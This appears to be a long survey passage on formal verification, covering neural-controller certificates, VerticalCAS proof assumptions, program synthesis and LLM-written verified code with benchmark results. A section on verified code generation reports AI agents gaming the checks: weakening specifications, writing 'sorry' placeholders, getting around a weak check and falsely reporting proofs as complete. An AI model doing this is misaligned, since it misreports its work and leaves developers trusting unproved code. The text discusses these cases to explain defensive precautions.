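Modelling choices can also change the verification result. The tool immrax treats the controller as reacting continuously, although the benchmarks specify one that updates at fixed intervals. When modelled as continuous, the controller for a single pendulum violates a requirement that the other three tools proved it meets.

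### Certificates that hold for all time

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is. Computing the reachable set one step at a time cannot prove this unless the set stops changing. The alternative is to find a function of the state for which a proof about one step extends to all later steps by induction.

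A *Lyapunov function* V is an energy-like quantity, like the one in VNN-COMP's quadrotor stability problems. For a resting state x*, it has to satisfy

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x;
V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*.

If V falls at every step, and V and g are continuous, the system settles at x*. In the halving example, V(x) = x² works because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. This argument covers every future step, whereas adding ranges immediately failed to give useful bounds on the same system.

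To check the second condition, Li and colleagues combine the plant, the controller and V into one large function,

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))),

and α,β-CROWN tries to prove that F is positive throughout a box of states, using the same bounds and splitting as for any network. At x* itself F is zero, so the verifier could split forever around that point. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. Their sample code requires V(g(x)) < 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001, which guarantees that V eventually falls to about 0.00001, but not that it reaches zero.

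The box causes trouble too, since a state can leave it while V is falling. Suppose every state with V(x) ≤ ρ lies inside the box. A state in that region can't leave it, because V would have to rise. The decrease only matters there, so the verifier has to prove, for every x in the box, that

V(x) > ρ or F(x) > 0.

Requiring F(x) > 0 on the whole box would be simpler, but Li and colleagues warn that this condition is likely to fail even when V is a valid certificate.

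A *barrier function* b proves something weaker, which is often what people want from a safety system. The plant doesn't have to settle anywhere, but it must never enter an unsafe state. The conditions are

b(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state;
b(x) < 0 for every unsafe state;
b(x) ≥ 0 ⇒ b(g(x)) ≥ 0.

If a car is closing on another at speed v across a gap p, and its brakes can reduce v by 5 metres per second every second, a natural choice is b = p − v²/10. This is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully until v reached zero. With a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, b is 10. After a second of full braking, the gap is 32.5 metres and the closing speed is 15 metres per second, so b is still 10. If the car instead coasts for that second, the gap falls to 30 metres, b is −10, and the brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

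Teuber and colleagues use the same idea in two stages. First, a person uses a theorem prover for physical systems to prove that a car stays safe forever if it takes only permitted actions. For cruise control, full braking is always permitted, while coasting or accelerating is permitted only when there is enough room. A network verifier must then prove that the network picks a permitted action in every state from which the car can still stay safe. This property concerns the network alone and has the form P ⇒ Q, so the verifier doesn't have to unroll the system over time.

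These conditions contain terms like v², but standard verifiers accept only linear terms. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that encloses the curve of each nonlinear term between straight pieces, then checks any counterexample against the exact curve. For cruise control, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove a network safe or list every region where it fails.

In their model the car in front keeps a constant speed, so the proof covers trips of any length on which that car never brakes. The competition's proof covers five seconds of braking. The methods don't require either limit, but a fair comparison has to account for both.

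The proof also requires finding V or b, often by training a second network to be the certificate. Any function that passes the check is valid, however it was found. Scale is a bigger problem. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that comparable infinite-time proofs had not gone beyond 30 units, and their own largest network had 270. One advance since then is a change to α,β-CROWN that more than halved the time to verify neural Lyapunov functions, according to its developers in the report by Kaulen and colleagues.

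### What the VerticalCAS proofs assume

VerticalCAS is an open-source research system that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. It is modelled on ACAS Xa, which *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) describes as the successor to the current warning system, TCAS. Once a second, a network receives the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time τ until the two are no longer separated horizontally, and outputs one of nine advisories. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

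Julian and Kochenderfer first proved that no such near collision was reachable at τ = 0, which took the verifier Reluplex 175 hours of processor time. For the later paper, they used a faster verifier, which took 5.5 hours on slightly larger networks. They also continued the analysis past τ = 0 until the reachable set stopped changing, 29 seconds later. No step leads out of such a set, so this guarantee holds for all time, like one from a barrier function.

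The original analysis assumes that

- there is one intruder, and it flies level;
- τ falls by one every second, so neither aircraft turns or changes speed in a way that alters the closing time;
- the encounter begins 40 seconds out, with no advisory in force;
- the measurements are exact;
- the pilot starts to follow each advisory at once;
- the pilot accelerates at between g/4 and g/3 for the weaker advisories and at g/3 for the stronger ones, then holds the required climb or descent rate. With no advisory in force, the pilot may accelerate at up to g/8 in either direction.

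These assumptions exclude ordinary events. An intruder may be turning, climbing after take-off, or following an advisory from its own warning system, and its transponder may come on late. A pilot may hesitate or obey a conflicting instruction from the ground, and a heavy aircraft at high altitude may be unable to climb as fast as the advisory requires.

Julian and Kochenderfer tested some of these cases. Near collisions become reachable if the pilot may respond up to three seconds late. Suppose the advisory is to descend but the pilot is still climbing. The aircraft passes above the intruder, the network switches to "climb", and the pilot now begins to follow the earlier advisory to descend. This can repeat until the two aircraft meet. The proof holds again if the network is blocked from reversing its advisory a second time.

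They also varied the pilot's acceleration. In the later paper, the assumed acceleration for the weaker advisories is 12.2 feet per second squared, and at exactly that value the guaranteed vertical separation at τ = 0 is 390 feet. If the acceleration can differ by up to 5 feet per second squared in either direction, the guaranteed separation falls to 101 feet, just above the limit. If it can differ by 6, the separation falls to 12 feet and the proof fails, although this could be due to over-approximation. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a probabilistic model of the motion instead of fixed limits, so its guarantees depend on those probabilities being correct.

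The competition version of VerticalCAS is just as sensitive to the pilot. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending. At 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved it safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and both found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst. (The benchmark counts any approach to within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude in the first ten seconds, when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so a violation isn't necessarily a near collision.)

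A related system, HorizontalCAS, advises turns instead of climbs. Julian and Kochenderfer proved it safe when the aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. They could not prove it safe at equal speeds, where the over-approximation lets the intruder chase the aircraft. The proof also failed when the measured position could be off by up to 5%, because in many cells the network could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn.

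Teuber and colleagues checked larger VerticalCAS networks from every state where a safe manoeuvre still exists, with 6 to 40 seconds left and a level intruder, rather than starting 40 seconds out. They checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", and found two safe and six unsafe. In one counterexample, the advisory changes from a climb to a strong descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

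## How a program is synthesised from a formal specification

A verifier receives a finished network and a specification. A synthesiser receives only the specification and has to find the program. Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, writes the problem as

find P such that for all x, φ(x, P(x)).

P now stands for the program, not for a precondition as before. The formula φ(x, r) is true when r is an acceptable result for the input x. Any precondition goes inside φ, in the form "if x is a legal input, then ...".

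A good φ describes the right answer without giving a way to compute it. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) specifies the whole-number square root of n as the whole number z for which z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². For n = 10, z = 3 is right because 9 ≤ 10 < 16, but the formula doesn't show how to get from 10 to 3. The synthesiser has to find a method that works for every n.

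### Reading a program off a proof

Manna and Waldinger treat synthesis as proving the theorem that, for every legal input, some output meets the specification. The proof must be constructive, meaning that it gives a method for finding the output rather than only establishing that one exists. The program is that method written as code.

Their complete example is whole-number division. Given i ≥ 0 and j > 0, the program must find a quotient y such that, for some remainder z,

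i = y·j + z and 0 ≤ z < j.

The proof works backwards from this goal. Next to each goal it keeps an output expression, which is the piece of program built so far. This expression starts as the unknown y.

1. Try y = 0. Since 0·j = 0, the goal becomes i = z and 0 ≤ z < j. Choosing z = i achieves this whenever i < j, so in that case the output is 0.
2. Try y = y₁ + 1 instead. Since (y₁ + 1)·j = y₁·j + j, the goal becomes i − j = y₁·j + z and 0 ≤ z < j. The output is y₁ + 1.
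3. The goal in step 2 is the original goal with i − j in place of i. A proof by induction may assume that the program, div, already works on smaller inputs, so y₁ can be div(i − j, j). This requires i − j to be a legal input, which it is when j ≤ i.
4. Either i < j or j ≤ i, so the two outputs combine into one program:

div(i, j) = if i < j then 0 else div(i − j, j) + 1.

For 7 divided by 3, this gives div(4, 3) + 1, then div(1, 3) + 2, which is 2.

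The induction in step 3 introduces the recursive call into the program and proves that the recursion terminates. This step requires the precondition j > 0, because i − j is smaller than i only if j is positive. With j = 0, the program would call itself with the same inputs forever.

The same proof also produces a program for remainders. If the output expression starts as z instead of y, the steps end with "if i < j then i else rem(i − j, j)".

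Someone who knows how to divide would naturally try y = 0 and then y = y₁ + 1, but a machine has to pick those steps out of all the ones its rules allow. Manna and Waldinger give a small example in which one goal and one known fact can combine in four ways, three of which lead to a useless goal. They describe a restriction that rules out those three, but they leave aside the general question of how to direct the search, and in 1978 they had no implementation. The prover also needs facts about the subject. Without the rule (u + 1)·v = u·v + v, the derivation would have stopped after step 1.

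### Guessing and checking

Another approach is to guess a program, check it, and use any mistakes to make a better guess. In *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012), the programmer writes a *sketch*, a program with some details left out, and the synthesiser fills them in by *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS). The synthesiser proposes a candidate that is correct on a short list of inputs, and its verifier checks the candidate on all inputs. If the candidate fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the synthesiser adds to the list.

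Take the maximum of two integers x and y. The specification for the result r is

r ≥ x, and r ≥ y, and (r = x or r = y).

Suppose candidate programs may use x, y, the comparison ≥ and "if ... then ... else", and the synthesiser tries shorter ones first.

| Candidate | Inputs on the list | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| x | none | fails on (0, 1), where r = 0 is less than y |
| y | (0, 1) | fails on (1, 0), where r = 0 is less than x |
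| if x ≥ y then x else y | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | proved |

To check the candidate x, the verifier uses a solver to search for integers x and y that violate the specification when r = x. Any pair with x < y violates it, and the solver returns (0, 1). No pair violates the specification for the last candidate. If x ≥ y, then r = x. Otherwise y is larger and r = y. All the conditions hold in both cases, so the check covers every pair of integers, although the list contained only two.

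The list saves many calls to the verifier. For example, the candidate "if x ≥ y then y else x" returns 0 on the input (0, 1), so the synthesiser can discard it after running it once. FlashFill also synthesises programs from examples, but here the examples come from a verifier instead of a user, and the loop stops only when the program meets the specification on every input.

The loop takes longer if the candidates can also use addition and the constants 0 and 1. The constant 1 and the sum x + y are both shorter than the correct program and give the right answer on (0, 1) and (1, 0). The verifier has to reject the constant with (0, 0), say, and the sum with (1, 1), so the synthesiser needs at least two more rounds.

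Practical problems can take hundreds of rounds. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) ran Cataclyst, a tool that fills in sketches of recursive functions. It solved 41 problems, trying 496 candidates on average and 2,552 at most. It failed on one, trying 4,795 candidates before reaching the 15-minute limit.

The loop must end if there are finitely many candidates, because each counterexample eliminates at least the candidate that failed on it. With programs of unbounded length, it may run forever.

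### What a grammar adds

In *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Alur, Bodik and colleagues make the restriction on candidates part of the problem. The user supplies φ together with a grammar, and the synthesiser has to find a program that satisfies φ and that the grammar can generate. For the maximum, a grammar might be

E → x | y | 0 | 1 | E + E | if C then E else E
C → E ≥ E

An expression E is one of the four symbols, a sum of two expressions, or a choice between two expressions that depends on a comparison C.

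The number of programs grows very quickly with their length, even in a language this small. With the four symbols and addition alone, the grammar generates 16 sums of two terms, 128 of three terms and 14,336 of five. It generates about 5.1 billion sums of ten terms, and an eleventh term multiplies that number by almost 14. Removing the two constants from the grammar would reduce the number of ten-term sums to about five million.

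Changing the order or the brackets in a sum does not change its value, so the 5.1 billion expressions compute only 286 different functions. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) uses algebraic rules of this kind to avoid generating equivalent programs.

The synthesiser also abandons an unfinished program as soon as it finds that no completion could be correct. In one example, the task is to insert a number into a list, and the specification requires the result to contain that number. An unfinished program that returns an empty list whenever the given list is empty already violates this specification, so the synthesiser can skip every program that starts this way.

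A grammar can also exclude every correct program. If the user leaves "if" out of the grammar above, it produces only sums, and no sum of x's, y's and constants equals the maximum for all inputs. A failed search therefore doesn't show that φ can't be satisfied. Polgreen (2019), in *Synthesis without Syntactic Templates*, adds that such restrictions are hard to write, particularly because they must contain any constants that the solution needs. A program that converts days to seconds might need 86,400, for example, and a user who knows to include that number has already worked out most of the program.

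For some specifications, a solver can avoid enumerating programs. Reynolds, Deters and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Quantifier Instantiation for Synthesis in SMT*, extract the program from a proof by contradiction. To synthesise a program for the maximum of two integers, the solver assumes that for some x and y, no result r meets the specification. Then r = x fails, so x < y, and r = y also fails, so y < x. This is a contradiction, so for any pair of integers, either x or y must meet the specification. The program returns x if x meets it and y otherwise, which simplifies to "if x ≥ y then x else y".

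This approach is close to Manna and Waldinger's, with a modern solver doing the proof. It is simplest when the specification mentions only one call of the program. A requirement like f(x, y) = f(y, x) compares two calls, so a solver can't satisfy it by choosing a result for one pair of inputs at a time.

### Programs that never stop

Programs that divide numbers or find a maximum take an input, return a result and stop, but the controller of a lift or a memory chip must keep responding to new inputs. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church raised the problem of constructing such controllers from a logical specification, which researchers now call *reactive synthesis*. In this setting, the input x and the output are both endless streams.

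The usual language for these specifications is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "G p" means p holds at every step, "F p" means p holds now or at some later step, and "X p" means p holds at the next step.

A standard small example is an arbiter, which shares one resource between two clients. Client 1 asks for the resource by setting a signal r1, and the arbiter gives it access by setting g1. Client 2 has r2 and g2. The specification is

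G not (g1 and g2)
G (r1 → F g1)
G (r2 → F g2)

The specification requires that the two clients never have access at the same time and that every request is eventually followed by a grant. An arbiter that gives access to client 1 on even steps and client 2 on odd steps satisfies all three lines. It needs only one bit of memory and ignores the requests, which this specification permits.

Synthesis tools treat the problem as a game. At each step the environment chooses the inputs r1 and r2, and the system responds with the outputs g1 and g2. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification. A specification is *realisable* if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does, and that strategy is the program.

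Suppose the specification requires each grant in the same step as the request, so that the last two lines become G (r1 → g1) and G (r2 → g2). The environment now wins by requesting access for both clients in the first step. An engineer can make the specification realisable again by adding the assumption that the two clients never make requests at the same time. This assumption is an environment model in the sense of the earlier sections. If both clients do make requests together, the proof no longer guarantees anything about the arbiter's behaviour.

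A specification can be unrealisable even if, for every stream of requests, some stream of grants satisfies it. For example, G (g1 ↔ X r1) requires a grant exactly when client 1 will make a request at the next step. The arbiter has to choose g1 before it receives the next value of r1, so the environment can always violate the specification by giving r1 the opposite value.

For any LTL specification, either the system or the environment has a winning strategy. A solver that finds a specification unrealisable can therefore produce the environment's strategy as evidence, which an engineer can use to see which requirement is too strong. The organisers of SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition, list 458 of its test specifications as realisable and 419 as unrealisable.

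### A doubly exponential cost

Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis is complete for *doubly exponential time*, as *Natural Synthesis* (2026) recounts. Roughly, this means the time can grow like 2^(2^n) with the length n of the specification. That expression is about 4.3 billion for n = 5, and each increase of n by one squares it, so it is about 1.8 × 10^19 for n = 6. Network verification is NP-complete, so a fast method for it may still be found, but it is proven that no method for LTL synthesis can be fast on every specification.

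The growth comes from what the system may have to remember. Solvers traditionally convert the formula into an automaton, a machine whose current state records everything about the past that could still matter, and then solve the game on its states. There are 2^n patterns of n bits, so a system that has to remember which ones have already appeared needs a separate state for each of the 2^(2^n) possible sets of patterns.

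The synthesised program can be short even when the game is huge. *Natural Synthesis* includes a detector that watches 27 clients, sends a signal once each has reported that it is finished, and then starts again. An automaton that lists its states one by one needs a state for every combination of clients that may have reported so far, which makes 2^27, or about 134 million, states. A circuit needs to store only 27 bits, one per client. At each step it records any new reports, and when all 27 bits are set it sends the signal and clears them. This takes fewer than 20 lines of code in a standard hardware language.

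One way to avoid the double exponential is to accept a less expressive language. The best-known choice is *GR(1)*, short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", which Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced in 2006. A GR(1) specification has rules about how the system and the environment may start and what each may do from one step to the next. Its long-term part must have the form

(GF a₁ and ... and GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ and ... and GF bₖ).

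"GF a" means that a happens infinitely often. So if the environment keeps doing everything on the left, the system must keep doing everything on the right.

The first arbiter fits this form if each client has an extra bit that is set while a request is waiting and cleared by a grant. Then "every request eventually leads to a grant" becomes "again and again, client 1 has no request waiting", with the same condition for client 2.

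A solver can decide a GR(1) game in time polynomial in the number of states. The number of states doubles with each extra yes-or-no variable, so the running time is exponential, rather than doubly exponential, in the number of variables. In 2007, this was fast enough for a group including Piterman and Pnueli to synthesise a real hardware component, an arbiter for AMBA, ARM's widely used design for connecting the parts of a chip.

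### What current solvers can do

In SYNTCOMP 2025, each tool had an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory per specification. *Natural Synthesis* reports that ltlsynt won the LTL track by solving 1,297 of 1,586 specifications, and SemML came second with 1,295. In *SemML* (2025), Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues report that their tool had previously won the competition's tracks for deciding realisability, which a tool called Strix had dominated for years. SemML uses machine learning to guide its search, but it still solves the game, so a poor guess slows the search without making the result wrong.

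The 82% success rate, which seems high for a problem with a doubly exponential worst case, depends heavily on how many small versions of problems the set contains. Many of the specifications are the same problem at different sizes. The detector, for example, appears with 27 clients and with nine smaller numbers. *Natural Synthesis* took 57 problems whose size can vary and set each to the largest size in the competition. The best conventional tools solved only 19 of them.

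More time probably wouldn't help much either. Egolf and colleagues ran ltlsynt on 433 realisable specifications from the same competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. It solved 396 of them, in 4.6 seconds on average, and the slowest took about five minutes, or about half the time allowed. It ran out of time on 34 and crashed on three.

Syntax-guided synthesis also had an annual competition, last held in 2019. *SyGuS-Comp 2018* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2019) describes a round with five solvers and more than 1,600 problems. More recently, Egolf and colleagues tested cvc5, whose predecessor won four of the five tracks in 2019. The newer solver completed 137 of 148 problems within ten minutes, in 1.8 seconds on average. The problems came from cvc5's own test suite, so the results may overstate its performance.

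PolySemist is a tool that completes sketches of distributed protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate. It solved 140 of 171 problems drawn from seven protocols, including two versions of Raft, which databases use to keep copies of their data in agreement. Each problem removes some of the conditions from one or two steps of a protocol that people had already designed. The answers are short, and those that the language model GPT-5 gave to the same problems averaged about 70 tokens, or a few lines of code.

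Large language models now do well on some of these problems too. GPT-5 solved 143 of the 148 syntax-guided problems with one attempt at each. *Natural Synthesis* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the 1,586 competition specifications when it could revise its circuits using a verifier's counterexamples.

### What the guarantee covers

A synthesised program satisfies the specification φ on every input that the precondition allows, and a synthesised reactive system satisfies it for every environment behaviour that the stated assumptions allow.

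This assumes that the synthesiser has no bugs, so Egolf and colleagues checked the results with separate tools. The tools confirmed all 137 of cvc5's programs and 354 of ltlsynt's 396 circuits. They ran out of time on the other 42 circuits, which shows that checking a circuit can take longer than constructing it.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a recursive program meets its specification. Egolf and Tripakis therefore have their tool accept a candidate once a search for counterexamples finds none. This is only a thorough test, so a theorem prover must then prove that the program is correct and stops on every input. With a language model to guide synthesis, the tool found programs for 30 of 32 specifications, compared with 22 for the best version without one. The prover succeeded on 17 of the 30 without help, and the other 13 needed proofs by hand.

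The specification may also include the size of the system. PolySemist checks each protocol with a fixed number of computers, so its guarantee for three computers doesn't extend to four. Engineers would prefer a single design that works for any number of clients, but constructing one from an LTL specification is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

When a search fails, the user often can't tell whether no program satisfies φ, the grammar excludes the programs that do, or the solver needed more time. Reactive solvers are more informative when they finish, because they can prove that a specification is unrealisable.

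Perception tasks such as recognising pedestrians have no complete specification φ. A person who labels photographs could take the verifier's place in the CEGIS loop and add each mistake to the list of examples, but could never establish that no mistakes remain. The loop would keep fitting a program to a growing list of labelled photographs, much as training fits a neural network.

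## Language models that write code together with its proof

Counterexample-guided synthesis works with any source of candidates, because the verifier checks every one. In *verified code generation*, also called vericoding, the candidates come from a language model. The model can write much longer programs than a search through a grammar can find, but it also has to write much of the proof. Checking a program with loops is undecidable in general, so verifiers for ordinary code rely on hints from the program's author.

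Most of this work uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus adds specifications to Rust. Both pass the routine logic to an SMT solver. Lean is a proof assistant in which the author writes the steps of a proof and a small program called the kernel checks each one.

### A program with its proof

This is whole-number division, Manna and Waldinger's example, in Dafny. The comments mark the role of each line.

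```
method Div(i: int, j: int) returns (y: int, z: int)
  requires i >= 0 && j > 0               // specification
  ensures i == y * j + z && 0 <= z < j   // specification
{
  y, z := 0, i;                          // code
  while z >= j                           // code
    invariant i == y * j + z && 0 <= z   // proof
    decreases z                          // proof
  { y, z := y + 1, z - j; }              // code
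}
```

A person supplies the first three lines, and the model writes the rest. Suppose its first attempt contains only the lines marked "code". That program is correct and would pass every test, but the verifier rejects it. The verifier doesn't run the loop. It considers an arbitrary round, with arbitrary values of y and z, and nothing tells it that i = y·j + z still holds at the end. It therefore returns an error for the "ensures" line, and the model adds an *invariant*, a statement that holds before and after every round. The verifier can now check that

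- the invariant holds at the start, because i = 0·j + i;
- each round preserves it, because (y + 1)·j + (z − j) = y·j + z, and z − j can't be negative while z ≥ j;
- when the loop stops, z < j, which together with the invariant gives the specification.

The "decreases" line shows that the loop stops. Since j is positive, z gets smaller in every iteration, and it never goes below zero.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) automates this exchange. A script gives the model a file with blanks for the code and the proof, inserts the model's answers, and runs the verifier. If the verifier returns errors, the script sends them back to the model. For most tasks, the model gets five attempts.

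The model may also rewrite the code to make the proof easier. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) had a model write four versions of a program for each of 73 tasks, combining arrays or lists with loops or recursion. The verifier accepted 96 of the 292 programs at first and 154 after two rounds of repair. At least one version passed for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single style.

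### An author nobody has to trust

If a sound verifier accepts a program, the guarantee holds regardless of who or what wrote it. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 wastes computing time, but the verifier rejects its false claims. This check doesn't require analysing the model's weights, the step that made the proofs about neural networks so hard.

This works only if the model can't change the specification. The easiest way to get any program accepted is to replace the "ensures" line with "ensures true". A model can also assume something false, from which anything can be proved, or in Lean write "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues therefore prevent the model from editing the specification and check its answers for such tricks. Yu and Martins also freeze the specification before repairing the code. Otherwise, the model might remove an error by weakening the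 specification instead of fixing the bug.

These precautions are necessary. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and verified, includes a case in which an agent got around a weak check and reported success. In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) describes an agent that reported a lemma as proved while its proof still contained a "sorry". Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, so a person can catch this without reading the proof.

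The resulting guarantee covers the program, not the language model that wrote it. Each new program from the model needs its own proof, and so does any change to an existing one. The proof also doesn't constrain what the model does while it works, such as which commands it runs on the developer's computer.

The specification of division, like the one for sorting, doesn't cover speed, so Dafny accepts the program above even though it takes a trillion loop iterations to divide a trillion by one. An incompetent or malicious author can do anything the specification doesn't rule out.

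### What models could prove in 2025

The vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues has 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Many are the same problem translated into another language. The headline success rates of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it, and the best single model did considerably worse.

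| Language | Tasks tested | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The tested tasks passed quality checks and exclude 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. But in a manual check of solved tasks, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so the success rates overstate how often a model solved the intended problem.

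The gap between the languages persists when the tasks are the same. On a set of 172 tasks available in all three, at least one model solved 96% in Dafny, 78% in Verus and 44% in Lean.

Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons. Dafny's integers can be arbitrarily large, whereas Verus has to handle Rust's machine integers, which have a maximum. In Verus, the division program would also need a proof that y + 1 never exceeds that maximum. This holds because y is never larger than i, but the model would probably have to state that. Verus is also newer than Dafny, so there is less Verus code to train on.

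In Lean, the model has to supply many steps that an SMT solver would find by itself. Models had trained mostly on Lean proofs in mathematics, not proofs about programs. The set-up also handicapped them. A person working in Lean constantly sees what remains to be proved, but the script sent the models this information only a few times per task.

DafnyBench is a separate, easier test. It supplies 782 programs with their specifications, and the model adds only the hints, such as invariants. Bursuc and colleagues report that success rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but the 68% is the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, while the 96% is again the share solved by at least one of several models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, so the like-for-like gain is 21 percentage points.

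### Harder problems and newer models

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, use 1,006 problems from programming competitions, with solutions in Rust and specifications in Verus. The median solution has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof. They tested ten models on each step separately and on the whole task, with one attempt per problem. The best overall, GPT-5.5, had these success rates:

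- 97.5% when writing code from the description in English;
- 57.2% when writing the specification from that description;
- 13.8% when writing the proof, given a correct specification and correct code;
- 6.8% when doing all three from the description alone.

The low end-to-end rate is close to the 7.7% that the separate rates would give if the three steps succeeded independently. GPT-5.5 could nearly always write a working program, but it usually couldn't prove to a verifier that the program was correct.

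The verifier's error messages made a large difference. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 14.5% after one round of repair and 48.5% after ten. With ten independent attempts and no error messages, it proved only 20.5%.

Models released since then have exceeded the proof figure. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the specifications and programs of 1,007 VeriContest problems into Lean, producing 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, for $1,792 in total and a median of $1.20 per theorem. The agents couldn't alter the theorems, and Lean's kernel rechecked every proof in a clean copy.

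The company behind this work sells the verifier, and its agents had better tools and more attempts than the models in the original test. But Serbanuta and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Opus 5.5 is newer than the published Verus proofs, so its training data may include some of them. Nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems, so the Lean result is harder to explain by memorization.

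Smaller models have improved as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts at a sample of ten theorems, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every effort setting but the lowest. The difficulties with Lean and Verus in 2025 therefore came more from the models and the number of attempts than from the languages.

These results don't update the 6.8% rate for the whole task, because Serbanuta and colleagues started from specifications and code that other people had already checked. Even if every proof succeeded, GPT-5.5's end-to-end rate could not exceed its 57% rate for specifications.

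### From exercises to whole systems

Competition problems are short and independent, while the parts of a real system depend on each other's specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, built a test from a real cryptography library, and the preliminary results in May 2026 were weak. Partial success also means less in a whole system. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of entire Lean repositories, counts a repository as solved only if the agent proves every requirement. An unproved requirement may still hold, but the code may also violate it.

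In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had models build key-value stores, simple databases that spread their records over several computers. Standard coding agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 met two of seven specifications. A system that develops code and proof together, and records why earlier attempts failed, met all seven; each took 6.8 hours and cost $106 on average.

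It is unclear how long such special machinery will matter. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports better results from an off-the-shelf coding agent than from systems designed to guide the proof. The agent wrote proofs one lemma at a time, which is easier than designing a database and its proof together, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Two larger projects appeared later in 2026. Ebner's SafeJIT is an engine for a subset of JavaScript. It includes a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Attackers often target such compilers because they can choose the program being compiled, and one wrong assumption in the compiler can let them corrupt memory. AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote both the engine and its proof in Lean.

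The theorem is that no input can crash the engine. It covers the final executable files for two types of processor and all the machine code the compiler could generate. It doesn't guarantee that JavaScript programs give the right answers (the engine could evaluate 2 + 2 as 5), so Ebner compared its output with that of an existing engine on a set of test programs.

In the other project, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), the verified program was xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching. People had already written the kernel, so the agents wrote only the proof and most of the intermediate specifications. The theorem implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in reply. It doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything, or that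 one process can't leak data to another.

The attempt to prove xv6 correct uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. For example, the kernel stored the number of links to a file without checking for overflow. If someone created too many links, the number became negative, and deleting a link then crashed the system.

The usual comparison is with seL4, whose developers published their proof in 2009.

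| | seL4 | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | about 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | about 6,500 lines of C |
| Author of the code | people | people | AI agents |
| Author of the proof | people | AI agents | AI agents |
| Length of the proof | – | 1.6 million lines | 485,000 lines |
| Effort | about 20 person-years | two researchers, 102 days | one researcher, four weeks |
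| Prompts | none | 6,058 | 182 |

Ebner attributes about 11 of seL4's 20 person-years to the proof and the rest to frameworks and tools. The proof therefore covered fewer than 800 lines of C per person-year. If both xv6 researchers had worked on the project every day, they would have spent 204 person-days, or about one person-year, including the time to build their framework. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus cloud machine rental. Ebner gives no price but reports 196 hours of model time.

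Neither project recorded human hours, the seL4 team had far less earlier work to build on, and SafeJIT's theorem is the weakest of the three. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 20. The xv6 proofs are public, so others can check them. Ebner hasn't yet released SafeJIT's proof, and an AI agent wrote the report about it, so its figures warrant more caution for now.

The new proofs are very long relative to the code they verify. According to Tan, published projects often have three to ten lines of proof per line of code. SafeJIT has about 75 and xv6 about 240, although the xv6 total includes proofs about several user programs, and tools generated a fifth of it. The proofs are long partly because both projects prove theorems about machine code, which removes the C compiler from the trusted base but adds a lot of detail.

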